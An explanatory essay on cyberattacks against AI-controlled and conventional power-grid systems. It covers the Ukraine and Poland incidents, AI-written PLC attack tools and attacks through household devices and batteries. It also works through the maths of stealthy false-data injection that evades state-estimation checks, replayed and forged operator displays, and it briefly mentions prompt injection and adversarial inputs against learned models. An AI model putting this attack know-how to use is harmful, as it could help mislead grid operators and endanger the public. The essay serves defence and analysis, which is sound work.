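# Cyberattacks on AI-controlled power, transport and financial systems, and whether unhackable defences can be built

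## How AI-controlled systems work and where they can be attacked

In an AI-controlled system, a learned model or some other automated decision-maker chooses actions that machines or markets carry out with little or no human review. A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that somebody wrote down. AI-controlled systems now trade electricity, drive taxis and place orders on stock exchanges. They have the weaknesses of any networked computer, plus some that come with the learned model. An attacker who controls or deceives one may be able to cut off power, crash a vehicle or move a market, whereas breaking into an office computer mostly yields data or money.

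The best-known cyberattacks on physical equipment, including those on Ukraine's power grid, hit ordinary automation with no learned model in it. They still matter because AI usually runs on top of that automation rather than replacing it. Whether anyone can defend both layers well enough for the system to be called "unhackable" depends on what an attacker can reach, which is easiest to see on a single machine.

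### A battery and its control loop

One example is a grid battery, a large bank of cells that charges when electricity is cheap and discharges when it is expensive. It also earns fees for helping to keep the grid's frequency steady. pv magazine Australia's *The state of charge* (2026) uses energy trading and two kinds of frequency payment together as a proxy for a battery's market value. Software operates the battery using a control loop, a repeating cycle of measuring, estimating the state, deciding and acting.

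Sensors measure the voltage, current and temperature of the battery's cells and the frequency of the grid, while data feeds supply market prices and weather. No sensor reads the battery's charge directly, so the software then estimates it from voltage and current over time. Meanwhile, a machine-learning model forecasts the evening price.

The decision is then a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the battery gives back 85% of the energy it takes in. Buying one megawatt-hour now at price *p* and selling it this evening at price *F* earns 0.85*F* − *p*, so charging pays whenever *p* is below 0.85*F*. At A$26, roughly the late-morning price in early 2026 according to pv magazine Australia's *No country for old peakers* (2026), and with an evening forecast of A$100, the margin is A$59 and the battery charges. With a forecast of A$30 the expected return is A$25.50, less than the purchase price, and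 the battery sits idle. (Real bidding software also counts wear on the cells and the value of keeping some charge in hand.)

The decision goes to an industrial controller, a small computer that operates physical equipment such as breakers, valves or turbines. Here it carries out the decision by setting the inverter, which converts between the battery's direct current and the grid's alternating current. The sensors measure the result and the cycle starts again.

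A real installation runs several such loops at once. The trading loop completes a cycle in minutes, the frequency-response loop acts within about a second, and a protective loop disconnects cells that overheat. Usually the learned model runs the slow trading loop, and the fast loops are ordinary automation. This limits the damage an attacker can do through the model. Manipulating it can lose money and strain the grid, but should not set the cells on fire as long as the protective loop accepts no commands from it.

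The same layering appears across industry, where engineers call such equipment operational technology. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, puts sensors and motors at the bottom, industrial controllers above them, then the supervisory systems that operators watch, and business networks at the top. Predictive models typically work in the operational layers and language models in the business layers, where they often use data that has already left the plant. Some recent industrial controllers run small pre-trained models for jobs such as spotting anomalies or balancing loads.

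An attacker can target any part of the battery's control loop. They can falsify the sensors' temperature or frequency readings, or alter, delay or block the messages that pass over the network between the sensors, the controller and the market. They can change the controller's program so that it issues commands the owner never chose. They can also tamper with the learned model's training data, which is a slower attack because the errors it plants can surface months later.

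Software updates are a particular risk because one vendor may supply hundreds of sites, and a single corrupted update would reach them all. CISA notes that some devices with built-in AI need an internet connection to function. It advises operators to ask vendors whether the product can run on the premises, and to push data out of the plant to the AI system so that the system has no standing access to the plant.

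Attackers can also target operators, by tricking one into revealing a password or by setting off false alarms until a real one goes unnoticed. AI may itself make operators more vulnerable. CISA warns that staff who rely on it heavily can lose the manual skills they would need when it fails.

### Three routes of attack

Which of these entry points matters depends on who is attacking. Security engineers describe the attacker in a threat model, which states what they assume the attacker knows, can reach and can do. One threat model for the battery might cover a stranger on the internet who can publish false information but cannot log in anywhere; another might cover a dishonest employee of the company that writes the updates. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do something its owner did not permit, and how serious it is depends on the threat model. For example, a maintenance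 port with no password is a minor risk if only trusted staff can open the cabinet, but a major one if the attacker is a contractor with a key.

Attacks on a control loop take three basic routes.

The most direct attack is a takeover, in which the attacker gains control of the computer that issues commands, and so of everything that follows those commands. A capable intruder can also make the operators' screens show normal operation, so that nobody shuts the system down.

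A second route is to tamper with the controller's inputs. A false-data attack leaves the controller running correctly but feeds it wrong data. For example, an attacker who lowers the battery's price forecast from A$100 to A$30 keeps it idle through the cheapest hours of the day. Learned models can be misled in further ways. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a learned model misreads it, such as a road sign with a few carefully placed stickers. Prompt injection places text or speech in a language model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. An outage notice containing a hidden instruction could mislead an assistant that reads such notices for a control room.

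The remaining route is to misuse a legitimate command. The command is valid, comes from an account authorised to send it, and has its normal effect, but the sender's purpose is harmful. Discharging one battery is routine, but discharging several thousand in the same second is a shock to the grid. In 2015, intruders cut power in Ukraine by opening breakers through the operators' own control software.

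The routes differ most in what a defender has to check. A takeover leaves something out of place on the computer, such as a changed program or a login by the wrong person, which integrity checks and access controls may catch. Those checks do not help against false data, because the program is intact and works as intended. The defender has to compare the data with an independent source, such as another sensor or a second price feed, or with a law of physics that accurate readings must obey. Misuse can pass both kinds of check, so the remaining defence is to limit how large a command can be, how fast it can take effect and how many machines it can reach, and to decide whether a second person must approve it.

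Attackers combine the routes. They may use a stolen password to take over a dispatch server, then send valid commands from it. It is still useful to distinguish the routes because a defence that completely closes one may do nothing about another.

### Accident and attack, safety and security

All of these failures can also happen without an attacker. Sensors break, forecasts miss, and a learned model becomes less accurate as conditions move away from its training data. CISA therefore distinguishes safety from security. Safety means protecting people and property from physical harm by the machinery. Security means the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and the systems that hold it. A security breach can cause a safety failure, as when a forged temperature reading lets cells overheat, but many breaches never do, and many machines are unsafe without any intruder.

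Components are more likely to fail together under attack than by chance. Suppose two temperature sensors each fail on one day in a thousand, independently of each other. Both will fail on the same day about once in a million days, or 2,700 years, which a safety engineer may accept. But if both run the same software with the same vulnerability, an attacker who can corrupt one can corrupt both at once. The failure of many units at once because they share a flaw or a dependency is called a common-mode failure. Such failures rarely happen by chance, but attackers look for ways to cause them.

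Interactions between systems can also cause problems that nobody intended. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which researchers increased the number of grid operators with AI capabilities. The performance of the whole grid began to decline because operators without AI struggled to interpret the unexpected actions of those with it. No real grid has shown this effect, but the simulations suggest that strange events should not always be blamed on an intruder.

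Safety and security can conflict. An emergency stop that anybody can press is good for safety, but it is also a legitimate command that anybody can misuse.

In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark asked how to turn today's "buggy and hackable computers" into robust AI systems that people can trust (quoted in PRI, 2017). He divided the work into verification, validation, security and control. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) defines all four. Verification is proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"). Validation, which the paper calls validity, is making sure that a system that meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviour ("Did I build the right system?"). Security is preventing deliberate manipulation by unauthorised parties, and control is keeping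 meaningful human control once the system is running.

### How much AI controls in late 2026

How far AI already controls these systems depends on what counts as AI. CISA's definition includes statistical modelling and the rule-based programs in industrial controllers, so by that definition AI has controlled factories for decades. The picture is more mixed for learned models.

AI control has gone furthest on the roads. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, with remote staff who can advise a car that gets stuck. In most private cars with automated steering, a human driver must still watch the road. Factory robots mostly repeat motions that an engineer programmed, though in some warehouses a learned model chooses how to grip an unfamiliar object. Some military drones steer themselves over the last stretch to a target. Programs place most of the orders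 on stock exchanges, too fast for anyone to review each one. Many of these programs follow fixed rules, and people choose the strategies and set the loss limits.

Electricity trading is moving the same way. According to pv magazine Australia, batteries set the price in about 22% of trading intervals in Australia's main power market in 2025, up from about 1% in 2020, so their bids now affect what everybody pays. In Germany, 24 companies that trade on behalf of batteries put themselves forward for pv magazine's *Marktübersicht Algotrader* (2026), up from 11 two years earlier. Some owners still use static bids. *'Set it and forget it'* (Bonner, 2026) reports an analysis by Gridmatic, a firm with an interest in the answer, that Californian battery operators were missing out on millions by doing so.

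In grid control rooms, AI mostly provides forecasts and advice. Of the grid operators that the International Energy Agency surveyed, 70% used AI for asset management and planning but only 23% in daily operations, according to *AI for the Grid*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The 23% overstates how many use AI for control, because it includes load forecasting. Operators also said they preferred software in an advisory role. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, likewise describes machine learning as a source of recommendations for human operators to act on.

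The newest projects also use AI for analysis and planning. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* describes US government funding, announced in July 2026, for models that would let operators consider far more scenarios than the handful they examine today. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reported in December that ERCOT and MIT were working on machine learning for planning new grid connections.

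*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey from Idaho National Laboratory, reports that utilities are still cautious about fully autonomous optimisation, but it counts Entergy Louisiana as a working case. Entergy's system reads smart-meter data, predicts which transformers are close to failure, and reroutes power or sends out crews. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages. Only the automatic rerouting puts AI in control in the sense meant here, since the maintenance forecasting leaves the work to people. Where AI does have control, CISA recommends limiting what it can do without a human in the loop and keeping conventional automation or manual operation as a fallback.

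AI has more autonomy at the edges of the grid, in equipment that utilities often do not own. RAND examined software that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings by itself. In a model of one very cold European week, the software more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Virtual power plants coordinate thousands of home batteries, electric cars and thermostats as if they were a single power station. According to CSIS, the US Department of Energy projects that they could meet 10 to 20% of peak demand by 2030.

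Each device in such a fleet is too small to matter alone, but the same software directs them all, which creates a risk of common-mode failure. Oversight is also weaker here. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector, and found that many smaller utilities, which face lighter rules than large ones, have moved quickly to cloud services. Learned models may therefore have the most autonomy in the parts of the grid that regulators monitor least.

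## Power grids: taking over controllers and spreading a blackout

An attacker who takes over a single grid battery mainly harms its owner. Blacking out a region is much harder, because engineers design grids to keep working when equipment fails. The attacker has to seize many machines at once or start a cascading failure, in which each component that shuts down pushes others past their limits and the outage spreads. Attackers have cut power to parts of Ukraine by seizing control equipment, but no cyberattack is known to have caused a cascade.

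### How a blackout spreads

Power lines store almost no electricity, so at every moment generators and batteries have to supply what customers are using. The grid's frequency shows whether they are keeping up. It is normally 50 hertz in most of the world and 60 in North America, and it follows the speed of the large generators. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

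When a grid suddenly runs short of power, its frequency starts to fall at a rate of *fP*/2*E*, where *f* is the normal frequency, *P* the shortfall and *E* the energy stored in the spinning machines. If a 60-hertz grid with 200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy loses two gigawatts of generation, the frequency falls by 0.3 hertz per second, so after two seconds it would be 1% too low if nothing responded. Fast reserves, including batteries, normally respond within that time. If they are not enough, automatic relays disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid. If the frequency keeps falling, power stations disconnect themselves to protect their turbines, which makes the shortage worse.

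Power lines can fail in a similar chain. A protective relay measures the current in a line and trips the line, by opening a breaker, if the current passes a limit. This protects the line but shifts its power to neighbouring lines. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 140 megawatts, bring a city 300 megawatts, 100 on each line. If one trips, the other two carry 150 each, which is over the limit. When the second trips, the third has to carry all 300, so it trips too and the city loses power.

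Grid operators guard against this by running the system so that the loss of any one major component leaves the others within their limits. In the example, they would hold the flow to 280 megawatts or build stronger lines. The precaution works well against chance failures, but an attacker can open several breakers at once.

Cascades also happen without attackers. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees while a software fault had disabled the alarms in the local control room. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, and most had it back within two days.

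### Ukraine, 2015 to 2022

The first confirmed blackout caused by a cyberattack happened on 23 December 2015, when intruders entered the networks of three Ukrainian distribution companies and opened breakers by remote control. About 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours, according to US government figures quoted in UA.News' *From NotPetya to Aeroflot* (2026). The attackers also damaged computers and disrupted communications, so staff had to restore power by hand. The case is so well documented that *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) uses it to test software that maps possible attacks.

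A year later, parts of Kyiv lost power for about an hour. This time the attackers used Industroyer, malware that could send commands directly to grid equipment, so nobody had to operate the breakers by hand. In the spring of 2022 Ukraine stopped an attempt to use a new version, Industroyer2. That October the attackers caused an outage during a wave of missile strikes, according to the security firm Mandiant, which investigated it. The number of customers who lost power and the length of the outage are not public.

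Researchers and Western governments blame all of these attacks, which were aimed at ordinary automation, on Sandworm, a group within Russian military intelligence.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during a spell of snow and frost, attackers struck wind and solar farms, a large heat and power plant and a manufacturing company in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, compared the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy.

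At least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with their grid operators after attackers broke in through remote-access gateways that were open to the internet and required only a password. Many devices behind the gateways still had their factory passwords, which the attackers used to damage the controllers that pass readings and commands between each farm and the grid operator. In many cases, they loaded corrupted software that made the controller restart endlessly. Some controllers could check whether an update had a genuine digital signature, but nobody had turned that check on.

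The farms kept generating power. CERT Polska concluded that the attackers' access had put generation at risk, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid. The attack still illustrates common-mode failure, because the sites had the same kinds of device with the same weaknesses, and the attackers could at least partly automate the damage. CERT Polska added that companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords across sites.

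The large plant supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska found signs of intruders there going back to March 2025, though it could not confirm that one group was responsible throughout. In December, intruders tried to spread a wiper, a program that destroys files, but the plant's security software blocked it.

The wiper at the manufacturing company was different, and CERT Polska believes a language model wrote most of it. It contained comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to leave. It also overwrote only scattered parts of files, apparently to save time, but this took longer than overwriting them completely.

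A more serious case came to light in August 2026. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes an attack on a second, smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Here the attackers did stop a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. Staff restarted the plant quickly enough that no customer lost heat or electricity. Because maintenance was under way, they assumed that a contractor had made a mistake, and they reported the stoppage for information only.

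CERT Polska spent more than three months tracing the turbine's shutdown to one of the wind farms. From there, the attackers had entered a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with remote sites. The industry treats such networks as isolated from the internet, but this one allowed any connected device to contact any other, including a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password. The wind farm and the plant had no other direct connection, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*.

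The attackers studied the plant for 11 days. On the last morning they stopped the controllers and set new passwords to lock the staff out. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups while the attackers were still in the network. This shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. The attackers wiped most of the other evidence, and the investigation succeeded partly because one router's log survived a factory reset. CERT Polska found the same network configuration at many Polish companies and believes it is common abroad.

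Investigators disagreed about who was responsible. CERT Polska traced the servers and routers behind the main attacks to a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. An FBI report had already linked that group to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, according to Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency*. The Slovak security firm ESET instead linked the malware to Sandworm. Dragos, an American industrial security firm, blamed a group it calls Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm. It had only medium confidence in that attribution, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Russia-affiliated Electrum hackers linked to cyberattack on Polish power grid*. CERT Polska considered the similarities in the malware too general to settle who was responsible, but could not rule out that Sandworm took part.

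In July 2026, Britain and the EU's member states formally blamed FSB Centre 16. CERT Polska has not attributed the attack on the second plant to anyone.

Official accounts of the danger also differ. According to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity. CERT Polska gives a similar figure, but for customers who receive heat from the large plant. It also found that the power system remained stable, which fits poorly with claims that a blackout was narrowly avoided.

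### Britain and Venezuela in 2026

A cyberattack took a British generator offline for four days in July 2026. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, called the generator "tiny" and said that nobody had lost power, according to Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026). The Telegraph, which broke the story, blamed hackers linked to Iran. The government had confirmed the incident but not blamed anyone when The Next Web published *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. The site's name and the method of attack are not public, so it is unclear whether the attackers stopped the generator or its owner shut it down as a precaution.

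The Venezuelan case could be far more important, but the evidence is weaker. Parts of Caracas went dark on 3 January 2026 during the American raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro. President Trump credited "a certain expertise that we have". Unnamed US officials then told The New York Times that a cyberattack had cut the power. They said most residents lost power for only a few minutes, but some districts near Maduro's location were without it for three days (Goodin, 2026, *Why I’m withholding certainty that “precise” US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity*).

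American forces could probably have used a cyberattack to cause the blackout during the Maduro raid. Former officials and security experts told Axios that the outage looked like a military cyber operation and that Venezuela's grid was already exceptionally fragile (*Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*, 2026). But Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* reports that photographs and videos show serious physical damage to at least three substations. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the blackout to physical means, including graphite bombs that short-circuit electrical equipment, possibly combined with cyber effects.

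Caracas suffered a blackout and physical damage, but only anonymous officials have said that hacking cut the power, and nobody has published forensic evidence. Wrecked substations would explain the longer outages. A cyberattack might explain the brief ones, but so might other causes, so Caracas is not a confirmed case, unlike Ukraine.

### AI-written attack tools

On 19 August 2026 five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts for breaking into a widely used family of Siemens industrial controllers. The attackers search for controllers that are reachable from the internet and have outdated software or weak passwords. The scripts are disguised as ordinary monitoring tools and can read and change a controller's memory and program. The agencies' warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), lists energy among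 the most targeted sectors. The attackers who stopped the turbine in Poland had shut down controllers from the same family, though the agencies do not link the two.

The advisory describes attackers who, the agencies believe, are testing their tools and learning how particular sites work so that they can cause disruption later. It does not report any loss of power. The attackers are using AI, but the controllers they target are conventional.

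According to the agencies, AI "dramatically" reduces the skill and time needed to build such tools. This is plausible, since much of the work is combining public documentation with known vulnerabilities. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found strong evidence that criminals and states were using AI in cyberattacks, but described its effect on the attacks' overall scale and severity as uncertain.

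### Attacks through many small devices

An attacker may be able to disrupt a power grid through customers' devices, without breaking into a power company. Air conditioners, water heaters, car chargers and home batteries increasingly connect to the internet, and switching on enough of them at once creates the same shortage as losing a power station.

Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor of Princeton University simulated such attacks in *BlackIoT* (2018). In their model of the Polish grid in the summer of 2008, a sudden 1% rise in demand set off a cascade that cut off 86% of the load. The extra demand overloaded lines that were already close to their limits, and when those lines failed, others became overloaded. To cause that rise, an attacker would have needed to control about 210,000 air conditioners, a number equal to 1.5% of Polish households.

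A year later Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick reached a more reassuring result in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*. They modelled a large North American grid and included its protective equipment in more detail. Attacks through household devices could split the grid into parts or force it to disconnect some customers, but in a wide range of cases the protections prevented a complete blackout. The two studies used different grids, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but they show how much the outcome depends on the state of the grid and on whether the simulated protections behave like real ones.

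Batteries are more useful to an attacker than air conditioners because they can switch between drawing power and supplying it. A 100-megawatt battery that goes from full charging to full discharging shifts the grid's balance by 200 megawatts. *Compromising 5.4% of Texas' Battery Fleet Could Black Out the Grid* (Alger, 2026) reports modelling by Centrii in which compromising that share of the fleet, about 1,500 units, could destabilise a grid serving 30 million people. Batteries International describes modelling that put the threshold for Britain much higher, at 29% of national capacity, or around 400 units. Centrii's figures come from simulations, and the company sells protection against such attacks. Grid operators already hold reserves against the sudden loss of large power stations, which is a similar shock.

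An attacker could also reach a whole fleet of home energy devices at once by taking over an inverter manufacturer's update servers or the software that runs a virtual power plant. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) warns that where a learned model makes the decisions, altered inputs or prompt injection could mislead it.

Nobody is known to have blacked out a grid this way. The attack on the Polish farms came closest. Dragos considers it the first major attack on small, distributed energy sources, but the attackers broke the communication links and left the inverters running.

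### Security rules and their gaps

Grid security rules focus on large installations. In the United States, mandatory standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) cover the high-voltage network and major power stations but mostly leave out local distribution and customers' devices. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* cites a NERC estimate that the US grid gains about 60 new vulnerable points a day. It also notes that budgets and security standards vary widely among the country's thousands of utilities.

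On 26 August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made grid equipment and software that could enable sabotage, according to *Siemens and OpenAI*, a post on the blog of the security company Rankiteo.

In the European Union, the NIS2 directive obliges energy companies to manage cyber risks and report significant incidents. This duty has limits because staff may not know they have an incident to report, as at the second Polish plant. CERT Polska now urges companies to report unexplained failures too. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still before Parliament in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, it was expected to become law late in the year and take a few years to have an effect.

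### What a catastrophic attack would require

All the confirmed attacks were small compared with the disasters that officials fear. Matthew van der Merwe of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, examines a catastrophic attack in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026). He asks what an attacker would have to achieve to do $100 billion of economic damage.

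His answer is a blackout that affects around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is 700 million person-days without power, at an implied cost of about $143 per person per day, or somewhat more than half of the American economy's daily output per person. GovAI estimates that this would be four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. A rough comparison with the 2015 attack in Ukraine supports that figure. If all 225,000 affected customers had lost power for the full six hours, the total would have been 1.35 million customer-hours. A week without power for 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as much.

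Van der Merwe considers two ways of getting there. One is to physically damage critical equipment, such as large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace. The other is to trigger a cascade and then sustain it. A cascade leaves most equipment intact, so operators can usually restore power within days, and the attacker would have to keep interfering while they tried.

He finds that attackers are limited by their capacity to coordinate many different skills across dozens or hundreds of targets, not by any single technical step. The Polish attacks show how hard this is. Hitting 30 farms was feasible because they shared devices and weaknesses, and losing all 30 would not have destabilised the grid. Stopping one small heat plant took 11 days of preparation, and some attempts on other equipment there failed, probably because the attackers' reconnaissance was incomplete. A week-long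 national blackout would need many such operations to be ready at the same time, against better-defended sites.

GovAI thinks an attack that does $10 billion of damage would be "qualitatively easier". At the same cost per person, that would mean cutting power to 10 million people for a week, or 70 million for a day. The one-day case is roughly comparable to the 2003 blackout, which did between $4 billion and $10 billion of damage by common estimates. An attacker who could start a cascade of that size would not need to keep the power off for a week.

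GovAI therefore advises against using the $100 billion scenario to trigger costly precautions aimed at that scenario alone. An AI system that let unskilled attackers carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. The most capable states may already be able to carry one out, but the prospect of retaliation deters them outside open conflict, so the added risk from better AI is unclear. Capability thresholds based on $10 billion attacks may be more useful.

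In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's published a more costly scenario, in which malware damages 50 generators in the northeastern United States and leaves 93 million people without power. It put the cost at $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cyberattack on US Power Grid Could Cost $1 Trillion* (2015). Even the lower figure is about $2,600 per person affected, against $1,000 in GovAI's estimate, so the estimates differ almost entirely in the harm they assume per person. Lloyd's described the attack as technologically possible but not necessarily likely, according to Fortune (2015).

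US officials are more worried about the present. In March 2026, Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting undersecretary of energy, said the threat was "escalating and intensifying" as the grid expanded to power AI, and he thought hackers were probably already inside infrastructure networks (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*). Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) raised the possibility of AI-enabled attacks blacking out whole cities.

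These warnings are compatible with much of GovAI's analysis. Hackers can have access to many networks and still be unable to cause a long national blackout. The dispute is over how long it will remain difficult to coordinate attacks across many sites. The Polish attackers had already automated part of their work, and the August advisory describes AI taking over the writing of tools. If AI agents could also study hundreds of different sites and time the attacks on them, far fewer people could attempt what now takes the resources of a major state.

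## False measurements: misleading a controller without taking it over

A false-data attack falsifies the measurements that a power grid's control computers rely on, without taking over the computers. The attackers who cut power in Ukraine, by contrast, first had to seize the computers that operate the breakers.

A faulty sensor's reading usually conflicts with good readings nearby, because sensors rarely fail in a coordinated way. An attacker, however, can choose several false readings that agree with one another. False satellite signals can mislead a drone in a similar way, and altered road signs can mislead a car. Researchers have worked out the theory in most detail for power grids, but there is no public record of anyone attacking a real grid this way.

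### How a control room checks its readings

Grid operators need to know the voltage angle at every substation, meaning how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference point. Differences in angle drive power along the lines. Software usually calculates the angles from power meter readings, a process called state estimation. It uses more readings than there are unknowns, so it can use the extra ones to check for bad readings.

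Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, an expanded version of their 2009 conference paper, showed how an attacker can get past that check. They use a simplified, linear model of the grid:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of *m* meter readings, *x* is the list of *n* unknown state variables (the angles), and *e* is the list of the meters' small errors. The matrix *H* converts any state into the readings that perfect meters would give. *H* depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines.

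The software chooses the estimate *x̂* that minimises the sum of the squared differences between the actual readings and those the estimate implies, giving accurate meters more weight. The solution is *x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*, where *W* contains the weights. The differences *z* − *Hx̂* are called residuals. If their overall size exceeds a threshold, the software signals that at least one reading is bad. Engineers set the threshold high enough that ordinary meter errors rarely cause a false alarm.

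Suppose two identical lines leave a substation and carry equal flows. A meter on each line measures its flow, and a third meter measures the total. The only unknown is the flow per line, in hundreds of megawatts, so *H* = (1, 1, 2). The readings are 1.02, 0.98 and 2.01. With equal weights, the estimate is (1.02 + 0.98 + 2 × 2.01)/6 = 1.003, or about 100 megawatts per line. The residuals are 0.017, −0.023 and 0.003, which are normal for meters with a typical error of 0.02.

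If an attacker adds 1.0 to the third reading alone, the estimate rises to 1.337. All three residuals then exceed 0.3, at least 15 times the typical error, so the test detects the attack.

A better-informed attacker adds 0.5 to each of the first two readings and 1.0 to the third. The estimate rises to 1.503 but the residuals do not change at all, so the readings are consistent with lines that carry 150 megawatts each. If the limit is 140, the operators may cut off customers to relieve an overload that does not exist. The attacker could also hide a real overload by subtracting the same amounts.

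The second attack works because (0.5, 0.5, 1.0) is *H* times 0.5. In general, an attacker who adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings, for any *c*, shifts the best-fitting estimate from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*. The new residuals are (*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*), which equal the original residuals, *z* − *Hx̂*, because the *Hc* terms cancel. A stricter threshold would therefore not help.

### What the attacker needs

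The attacker has to know *H* and be able to alter the right meters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both are difficult. *H* changes whenever equipment fails or goes out for maintenance, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are inside guarded substations.

However, an attacker may need to alter only a few meters. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on a standard test grid with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters. Altering four meters was enough to introduce some error, because one of the state variables affects only four readings. Introducing a specific error into a specific variable typically required altering about ten. These figures assume that the attacker can pick the best meters. An attacker with access to a random selection would need 30 to 70% of all the meters for a reasonable chance of success.

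Real power flows are not linear, so an attack based on the simplified linear model leaves some trace. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) gives the matching attack for real flows as *a* = *h*(*x* + *c*) − *h*(*x*), where the function *h* gives the readings for each state. To calculate it, the attacker needs a good estimate of the grid's current state as well as its layout.

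Machine learning may reduce how much an attacker has to know. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2026) describes a neural network that learns from past readings how power flows relate to voltages, then generates plausible false readings for the meters the attacker controls. The paper tests the attack against ten learned detectors and conventional bad-data tests. The attack scored 18.69% on a measure that combines stealth with impact, compared with 5.61% for the best competing attack. This score is useful for comparing methods, but it does not measure how much power anyone would lose. The attacker still needs the past readings and access to the meters.

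The harm from a false estimate also depends on what operators do with it, and Liu and colleagues note that experienced staff may notice that something is wrong.

### Protected meters and a changing grid

The obvious defence is to protect some meters so well that nobody can alter them. In the three-meter example, protecting any one is enough, because every false state would require a change to all three. Ruling out every undetectable attack on a larger grid takes many more, because the readings from the protected meters must be enough on their own to determine the whole state. That requires at least as many protected meters as there are state variables, or about 300 of the 1,122 meters in the test grid. Protecting fewer can still block the easiest attacks.

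Operators can also change *H* before the attacker can learn it, which is known as moving-target defence. Some grids have devices that adjust the electrical properties of a line, and operators could use them to make small, unpredictable changes. An attack based on the old *H* would then leave larger residuals. The defence gets weaker if the attacker can learn the new *H* from fresh readings before the next change.

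### Stuxnet and forged displays

False data can also hide a takeover from operators. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It took over conventional industrial controllers that used no AI. The security consultant Ralph Langner, who analysed the code, found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it manipulated the plant's valves. Another version changed the centrifuges' speed. By common estimates, Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it.

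A recording can give an attack away because it does not respond when an operator changes something. In 2017 Luis Garcia and colleagues demonstrated Harvey, research malware that avoided this problem. It ran inside an industrial controller and used a model of the power system to calculate the readings operators would expect after each command. They tested it on a laboratory grid.

Attackers have recently falsified displays at American facilities too. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), issued with six other agencies, describes attacks since at least March 2026 on controllers in the energy, water and government sectors. The attackers manipulated the data on operators' screens. They also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without anyone knowing. At one site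 they left the controller's normal program in place but added instructions that overrode its safety limits. A few of the attacks disrupted operations and cost the victims money. In these cases the attackers took over ordinary automation and used the false data to deceive people.

*Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009), by Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli, proposed adding a secret test signal to the control input to expose replayed recordings. For example, a battery's controller could vary its output at random by a fraction of a percent. Real meters would show the same pattern a moment later, but a recording from the day before would contain an older one. The method slightly reduces efficiency because the controller keeps departing from its best setting.

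The signal has to stay secret, because malware that can see each command, such as Harvey, could calculate the right response and forge it. A simple version of the test also misses an attacker who adds a constant amount to live readings, because the readings still contain the expected pattern.

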